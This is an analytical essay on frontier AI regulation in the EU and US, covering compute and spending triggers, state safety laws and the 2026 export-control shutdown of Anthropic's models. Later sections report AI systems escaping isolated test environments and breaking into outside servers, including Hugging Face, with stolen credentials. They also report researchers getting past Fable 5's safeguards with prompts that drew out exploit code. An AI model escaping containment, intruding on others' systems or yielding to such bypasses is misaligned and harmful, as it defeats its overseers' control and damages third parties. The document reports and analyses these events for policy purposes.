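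The Digital Markets Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is large enough and its service has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature only in October 2024, so the feature has not existed long enough for the presumption to apply. The Commission can designate a company without the presumption, but only after a market investigation.

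As a gatekeeper, OpenAI could face duties similar to Google's, such as not favouring its own shopping service when ChatGPT suggests where to buy something. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google for, among other things, favouring its own services in search results. According to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), the Commission also specified which anonymised query, click and ranking data Google must share with rival search services, a decision Google has appealed. Fines for gatekeepers can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, compared with 6% under the DSA.

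For now, OpenAI may gain from the DMA. Search Engine Journal reports that chatbots with search functions can qualify for access to Google's data if they meet the DMA's own definition of a search engine. The designation under the DSA doesn't decide whether ChatGPT meets that definition, but it would be awkward for OpenAI to deny that ChatGPT is a search engine under one law and claim that it is under the other.

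### The prospects of a court challenge

OpenAI had not publicly challenged its designation when the Commission announced it, The Next Web reported. A company has two months and ten days from notification to challenge a designation before the EU's General Court. That period ended in November 2026, although the court can take some weeks to publish a new case.

OpenAI would have had little chance of winning a dispute over its user numbers. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the General Court's ruling of October 14, 2026 on a challenge by the company behind Stripchat, an adult video site. The company had counted about 31 million users after subtracting 49% of its visitors because they left after viewing one page. The Commission thought the visitor figures already excluded these people and used about 62 million. The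 court held that the Commission could reject a company's method if it gave sufficient reasons, even though the Commission had never prescribed one. OpenAI's position would be even weaker, because the Commission used OpenAI's own figure.

OpenAI would instead have had to argue that a system that writes answers is not an intermediary. It has treated ChatGPT as subject to the DSA's general search engine rules in its transparency reports since 2024, which weakens that argument. It would have a stronger, narrower argument that conversations without web search are outside the designation, and it could still make that argument in court if the Commission fined it over such a conversation.

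## Laws that make frontier AI developers a category of their own

The EU supervises ChatGPT's search service because of how many people use it, and that supervision covers training only indirectly. Four other laws, from the EU, California, New York and Illinois, apply to developers based on how they train their models. None requires a licence in the strict sense, because a developer that meets the requirements can train and release a model without anyone's permission. The closest thing to a licence is a form that New York and Illinois will require large developers to file from January 2027.

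### Triggers based on a model, a use or a company

A legislature can attach AI duties to a model, a use or a company. Duties attached to a model depend on one of its properties, usually the amount of compute used to train it. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of at least $100 million. It would have required their developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid disasters such as mass casualties.

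A use trigger applies when someone uses AI for a listed purpose, such as hiring or lending. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who prefer to regulate companies, criticise a 2025 Texas bill of this type, HB 1709, which would have required impact assessments for any AI system with a material effect on a person's access to jobs or services. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, because it determines who sees the advertisement. Use rules also put the duty on people who can do little about the gravest risks. If training has left a model with a tendency to deceive, its users can rarely detect this and may themselves be deceived.

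The EU's AI Act uses a model trigger. The three American states combine a model trigger with an entity trigger, which depends on a property of the company, such as its revenue or research spending.

### The EU's models with systemic risk

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model belongs to the "systemic risk" class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as test results and the number of business users.

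The provider must then evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply regardless of revenue, so a company that has never sold anything can fall into the class with its first model.

The notification is a form of registration. But Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power could have much the same effect as refusing to approve a model, except that the Commission would normally use it after the model was on the market.

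### California's two tiers

California's SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The enacted text, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives the two tiers different duties.

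Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses. The developer must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities.

A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework has to explain how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, when it uses outside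 evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers set during training that a thief would need to copy the model.

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

The weakness of SB 53 is that each developer writes its own framework and the state cannot reject one as too weak. The Attorney General can sue a company for breaking its own rules, which gives companies a reason to promise less. The law's publication requirement limits this incentive somewhat, because a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

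### Registration in New York and audits in Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a replacement text on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's thresholds and most of its duties, but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of California's 15 days. It also creates a specialist office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that fought the federal charter for financial technology firms. The office can write rules and consider additional reporting duties.

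New York also forbids a large frontier developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement names the company's main owners and contacts, and the company must renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. This is a registration rather than a licence, because the Act doesn't let the office refuse or cancel a statement on the grounds that a developer is unsafe. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. Over a year that comes to $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company in the category. Hadfield's proposed register would be much stronger because it includes an off-switch.

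Illinois followed on July 6, 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds and requires a similar disclosure statement every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the yearly independent audit as the most significant difference from the other two states' laws. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

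The audit should expose a developer that ignores its own framework, but it may not expose a weak framework, because the auditor examines the developer's compliance with the law rather than the safety of its models.

Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Because these states use the same definitions, developers have so far avoided the conflicting thresholds that Ball and Ramakrishnan feared, though the states could still interpret the definitions differently.

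### Supervisors, penalties and dates

The four laws differ most in the size of their penalties:

| Law | Supervisor | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2, 2025; fines August 2, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General sues | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
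| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois Act | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General sues | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Disclosure statement January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 |

A developer with €10 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to €300 million in the EU, while a first violation in any of the three states would cost it at most $1 million. Amendments to SB 53 cut California's maximum from $10 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. SB 53's penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no penalty if they don't.

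### Compute as a measure of danger

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often need a rough measure, but they argue that training compute is becoming a worse one. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason before answering, and it performed better on many tasks when it had more time to do so. Its capability therefore depended partly on the computing power it used while answering, which a training threshold does not measure. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

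A compute threshold can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, models well behind the frontier will exceed any fixed threshold, and regulators with few technical staff will have to spend time on them.

Counting the operations is also difficult. Developers now do more of their training after the original run, and they use existing models to generate training material, called synthetic data, for new ones. All three state laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error on tasks with a measurable result. A recital in the AI Act also counts the generation of synthetic data, which the state laws don't mention.

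The omission could decide whether a law applies. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the original run, 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate synthetic data. The first two add up to 9 × 10²⁵, below the states' threshold, but including the synthetic data brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, above it.

The thresholds also don't count the computing power a model uses to answer questions. A developer could run a hundred copies of a small model as a team, and the team might be more capable than a large model above the threshold.

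A law could avoid these problems by covering developers whose models have dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a developer could then stay outside the law by not looking for such capabilities. The objection is strong while most of the evidence about dangerous models comes from the developers themselves, but weaker if a regulator can test models on its own initiative, as the Commission can in some circumstances under the AI Act.

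Their evidence against compute shows more clearly that a threshold can miss a dangerous model than that it will miss a leading company. They concede that the most powerful models of the next few years are likely to exceed today's thresholds, and one such model is enough to make its developer a frontier developer under California's SB 53. But most of the law's duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the same company separately trained a small model as capable as its large one, it would not have to publish a report on the small model, and the law would only encourage it to report an incident involving that model.

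### Risks that no single model creates

Even a perfect measure of a model's capability would miss some of the risks a developer creates. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the examples of the theft of an algorithm and a poorly vetted employee who sabotages the company's safety systems. A developer might also quietly abolish an internal committee that had the power to stop a dangerous project.

Two models can be more dangerous together than separately. Suppose a company has an agent that can plan and carry out long tasks but has no special knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model whose training included unpublished data on pathogens. Tests of each model alone might find an acceptable risk, but a person with access to both could combine the agent's planning ability with the weaker model's knowledge. Whether anyone gets that access depends on the company's security.

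For this reason, Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover a developer's activities as a whole. A company might regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any model it was training, storing or using. Lawmakers would not have to define a "new model", which is hard when developers constantly adjust and combine existing ones. SB 53, by contrast, requires a report for each new or "substantially modified" model and leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides that a modification is substantial.

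The state laws already contain some of what Ball and Ramakrishnan want. The framework must cover internal governance, internal use, and how a model might get around oversight. But the security requirement mentions only model weights, not the algorithms behind them. A rival that stole a valuable training method could use it to build a powerful model without copying the weights.

### A trigger of $1 billion in research spending

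Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for an entity trigger. It would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, on AI research aimed at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person or better. They present the figure as an illustration and mention alternatives, such as counting only spending on computing.

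They expect this trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the group of companies at the frontier, which they estimate at five to ten firms in the United States, changes more slowly than the models do. Legislators without technical training can also understand a budget more easily than a training method. A high threshold would exempt start-ups and let a regulator with few experts concentrate on the largest developers.

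Spending is a better guide to research than revenue is. A start-up that has raised $3 billion to build a frontier model but has no product has no revenue, so it would fall outside California's upper tier however large its model. It would meet the $1 billion spending test in the first year it planned to spend that much, so the test can bring a company under supervision before it trains its model.

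Revenue is easier to check than research spending. Companies already report revenue to tax authorities and investors, whereas a developer may use the same chips to train one model and to answer customers' questions with another. Someone would have to decide how much of the chips' cost counted as research, so a legal threshold based on research spending would create some accounting disputes.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update SB 53's definitions. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A trigger based on planned spending would let companies tell in advance, but would be harder for outsiders to verify.

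### Three developers under each trigger

Three hypothetical companies offer their models in the EU and in all three states. The first is a large laboratory. The second is a small firm that has trained one very large model. The third is a rich company that spends heavily on research but trains small, efficient models.

| | Large laboratory | Small firm | Rich company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model (operations) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁴ |
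| Revenue last year | $8 billion | $40 million | $20 billion |
| AI research spending last year | $6 billion | $400 million | $3 billion |
| EU presumption (above 10²⁵) | Caught | Caught | Not caught |
| State lower tier (above 10²⁶) | Caught | Caught | Not caught |
| State upper tier (above 10²⁶ and $500 million in revenue) | Caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Sample entity trigger ($1 billion in research spending) | Caught | Not caught | Caught |

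The large laboratory falls under every trigger, so the choice of trigger matters mainly for the other two. The small firm has to meet the EU's full duties for systemic risk but only the basic duties in the American states. If its revenue rose to $600 million in 2027, it would enter the states' upper tier in 2028 even if its model had not changed.

None of the four laws covers the rich company unless the Commission uses its power to designate a model below the threshold. This is a serious gap if the company's small models are as capable as the laboratory's large one, but it is the right result if they only recommend films. The sample entity trigger would also exclude a company whose models only recommend films, because it counts only research on broadly capable models.

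A law that applied to any developer above either 10²⁶ operations or $1 billion in research spending would cover all three. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for such combinations. The small firm would then need lighter duties than the others, as it has in California, because full audits and reporting could consume much of its budget.

### Split companies and dangerous models from small firms

One objection to an entity trigger is that a company could divide its research budget among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with this. Courts can sometimes hold a parent responsible for a subsidiary it has misused, and banking regulators treat companies under common control as connected. They add that evasion would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

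They are probably right that a regulator would notice. But their sample wording refers to "an individual or entity", so the regulator might have to persuade a court to count the subsidiaries together. Legislators can avoid that dispute by writing a group test into the law, as the EU did for securities dealers. The three states have done so for revenue by adding the revenue of every company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or has the same owner. They would not count the revenue of a cloud company that has a large stake in the developer but no control over it.

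Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that regulating the largest developers would not be enough if many firms could build models capable of helping to create biological weapons. They argue that it would still be necessary, because the most advanced models would bring additional risks, such as sophisticated deception during training. They admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure from attack.

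This is a reasonable defence of having an entity trigger, but not of relying on one alone. If Goldstein and Salib are right that rivals catch up quickly and cheaply, a dangerous capability could reach smaller firms soon after it appears at a large one. California's legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need additional legislation.

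### Compliance and enforcement in 2026

In California, anyone can check whether a large developer has published a framework, but it is much harder to know whether they report incidents, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries of the reports in 2027.

An incident in July 2026 exposed a gap in the law. During a test, an OpenAI system escaped an environment that should have been isolated and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the system used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

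SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report this attack. A loss of control is a critical safety incident under the law only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the known damage is far below the law's thresholds for a catastrophe. The attack could still qualify if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, which would depend on details of the test. The State Assembly's analysis shows that legislators had deliberately narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

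California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and later served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. Bonta sued on November 16, 2026. The suit calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and relies on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

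The Associated Press doesn't mention SB 53 in its account of the claims. The older laws had a practical advantage for Bonta because he wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he considers risky, while SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 also leaves duties under other laws in place, so a developer in the new category can still be sued under laws that apply to every business.

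Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. Anthropic had disclosed that its models escaped test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations.

In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two further laws. One sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and the other creates a state register of auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Newsom had vetoed tougher rules two years earlier, as Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. On September 18 he ordered state agencies to speed up both laws and gave a group of experts two months to recommend changes. The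 proposals they had to consider included placing independent inspectors inside developers' laboratories, requiring an emergency shutoff for frontier models, and treating a loss of control like the Hugging Face attack as a critical safety incident (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"*, 2026).

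## US export controls used to approve AI model releases

In June 2026 the federal government forced two models offline using export control law, which exists to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign adversaries. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the release of its newest model at the government's request. No statute required OpenAI or the developer of the other two models to get permission before releasing a model, and both companies remained free to develop AI without a licence. The government's intervention was closest to model approval, because the government decided when a particular model could reach the public. In September, California asked experts whether it should require an emergency shutoff for frontier models.

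### The voluntary testing order of June 2

The policy began with Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the executive order that followed to the model's hacking abilities. Some officials had publicly compared the oversight they planned to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order that President Trump signed on June 2 was much milder. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a scheme with four steps:

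1. The National Security Agency sets a threshold for hacking ability, using classified tests. A model above it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before any outside partner receives the model.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

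Joining is voluntary, and the order gives the government no power to stop a release based on what it finds. The order also states that nothing in the scheme authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. An early analysis in Just Security noted that the order could not lawfully have created such a requirement, because it relied on no statute that allowed one.

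The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had already voluntarily agreed to give a federal standards agency access to major models for testing before and after release. The new trigger measures what a model can do, which avoids the main weakness of the training compute thresholds in state laws. But it covers only hacking ability, and because the threshold is classified, a developer has to ask the government whether a model has crossed it.

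### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 went with fewer safeguards to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

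In a letter Anthropic received on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to apply for a licence before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick did not explain why it was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

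The restriction did not apply to Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. A customer in Chicago with an American bank card might be a French student on a visa, and answering that student could breach the order. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone that evening. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites reports that the company had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

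The restrictions ended in stages. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and that Fable 5 stayed offline. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

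By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stopped more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Other developers cannot tell whether the government would expect the same of them, because the two sides negotiated these terms privately.

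### When using a model counts as an export

Export control law covers goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers it under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

Showing controlled blueprints to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, just as sending them abroad does. The law calls this a "deemed export" because it treats the disclosure as a shipment to that person's home country. If an engineer in Texas gives controlled source code to a Brazilian colleague, the company has exported the code to Brazil. US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, but people on work or student visas do.

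A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, so the legal dispute turns on what Anthropic releases when a customer uses its model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things the government might have wanted to control:

- **The model weights.** These numbers are the clearest example of controlled technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on them would affect foreign employees who work with them, not customers.
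- **Dangerous answers.** Instructions for a cyberattack might count as information needed to use a controlled hacking tool. That could justify blocking such answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters didn't work.
- **Any use of the model.** The June 12 letter went this far, so it covered a request for a recipe as well as a request for an exploit.

The broadest version has the weakest legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the weights or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, and companies have relied on these opinions since. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote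 access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

Commerce's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights. The laboratory can do this through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. But ordinary software carries a similar risk. A skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet giving the program to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export. Distillation is also a poor reason to cut off someone who asks ten questions a week, since a developer could limit or investigate accounts that ask millions.

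### The authority Commerce cited

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. The first, in the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports because they might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. It is confidential and takes effect at once, without the notice and public comment that a general rule requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes these letters as a fairly regular tool for stopping sales of chipmaking equipment and semiconductors to particular Chinese buyers.

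Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But the regulation covers specific countries, such as China and Russia, whereas the letter applied equally to civilians in countries such as Canada. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

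On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had completed the interagency review and public notice that the Act requires before the department can identify a technology as emerging (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

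No court has ruled on whether the government had statutory authority to issue the directive. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the government did not. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for a judge to undo. Courts may not test the government's reading of the law until it uses the power again.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

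On June 26, the day Commerce partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". On July 8 the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

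OpenAI agreed to a request, and nobody has published an order compelling it to. But the government had just taken a competitor's best models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to expect similar treatment if it refused. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the episode as evidence that the June 12 letter was the start of a general policy rather than a measure against one company.

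The government had not yet finished the voluntary framework. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that it did so around August 1 and that the White House said it would keep the text secret. On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, along with the names of the trusted partners and any records identifying the framework's legal authority. The nonprofit later went to court.

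On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) notes that the list of withheld records includes a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides reached in September.

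In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) writes that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had read it, or whether a developer that joined could still show its models to other governments. The last question matters in practice because the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

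### Comparison with an ordinary licence

The Administrative Procedure Act sets a minimum standard for licensing by federal agencies. An agency must decide an application within a reasonable time. Before it withdraws a licence, it must normally give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply, although it can act faster if the holder broke the rules wilfully or if public safety requires it. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from these requirements and from the usual provisions on court review. The two releases in June compare with an ordinary licence as follows:

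| | Ordinary licence | Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Limited release of GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A statute or public rule | None published | None published |
| Deadline | A reasonable time, often a fixed one | None; the controls lasted 18 days | None announced; clearance took 12 days |
| Reasons | Written notice of the facts | Legal provisions, but no evidence | None published |
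| Appeal | Usually a hearing, then a court | A court, on narrow grounds | No order to appeal against |
| Equal treatment | The same rules for similar applicants | An order to one company | A request to one company |

Both decisions were fast by the standards of licensing, since a bank charter or an aircraft certificate takes far longer than 18 days. The lack of criteria was a greater problem than speed, because Anthropic could not know in advance what would trigger an order or what would end it. The four members of Congress had to ask Lutnick both questions, and who in the administration would decide. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "almost vibes-based" in comments that PYMNTS reported.

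The Atlantic Council proposes that the government should have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before it suspends a widely used model. The government would have to send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless there was new evidence. The expiry rule would have made no difference in June, because Commerce lifted the controls in less than 30 days. The written finding could have mattered more, because officials would have had to explain what Fable 5 could do that other models on the market could not.

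When Anthropic tested the exploit from the Amazon report, every model it tried could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If those results are right, Commerce restricted one of many models with the same ability, which raises a question of equal treatment. Small developers have a separate complaint about the August framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies had read it while most open-source developers had not seen it, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it published.

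### The government's security case

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. According to Rozenshtein's summary of that account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Sacks described the result as a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. The Atlantic Council cites a Politico report in which an anonymous White House official called the controls "a last resort" and said the administration had first spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate.

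The argument for this is serious. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using hacking skills that Anthropic itself ranks above those of nearly all human experts. If someone found a way to remove those safeguards entirely, attackers could use the skills within hours, long before an agency could write a rule. Some secrecy also makes sense, because a published test could help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold, and a detailed public explanation of a bypass would teach people to use it.

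The public evidence about Fable 5 supports a fix more than a shutdown. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and repair its flaws. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. Anthropic also reported that government researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Most of these claims come from a company with a large financial stake, but the government has published no test results that contradict them.

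The two sides disagree about how reasonably Anthropic acted before the letter arrived. If the company refused to act on a credible warning, as Sacks says, the government needed a way to compel it. The power to order a repair within a few days would have met that need without cutting off customers unconnected to the problem.

### Critics on the right and left

*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the June 2 order was never really voluntary and that events confirmed this within weeks. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, objects to the intervention itself. It notes that all software has flaws that need patching, and asks whether the government now has a "kill-switch" to use whenever someone reports a flaw. RANE, which advises companies on political risk, says delays could help Chinese developers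 sell competing models.

The centre-left Center for American Progress worries more about who holds the power. It accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model and that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. But it argues that because the list of trusted partners is secret, an administration could give its own party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the opposition. The example is hypothetical, but such favouritism would be hard to detect with an unpublished list.

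Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, by a writer who favours oversight, calls the result "the worst version" of licensing because it is arbitrary and comes after release. Anthropic's position is similar. On the day of the shutdown, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute. R Street's objection would also apply to many such statutes, but the other critics mainly object that Congress never defined the power. Several bills now before Congress would define it.

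### The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation

The Pentagon used a general power against Anthropic before the Commerce Department did. Early in 2026 it designated the company a supply-chain risk in their dispute over limits on the military's use of Claude. The Atlantic Council notes that the label is usually reserved for foreign adversaries. It marks a supplier as one the military should not rely on, whereas European authorities supervise a supplier more closely when they designate it as critical to finance.

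Courts have reached opposite results on two versions of the designation, which rest on different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

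Any developer that runs its own model can change or restrict it, so the majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. That reasoning is also in tension with the export controls. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to restrict its models at a few hours' notice, while the Pentagon was arguing that the company had too much control over them.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June 12 letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, which encouraged the suspicion that the controls were a punishment. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is only partial evidence against that, because OpenAI could negotiate before its launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers were already using.

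### Audit deadlines under the White House Accord

The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Officials met six signatories on December 3 to set dates for carrying it out: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the main ones:

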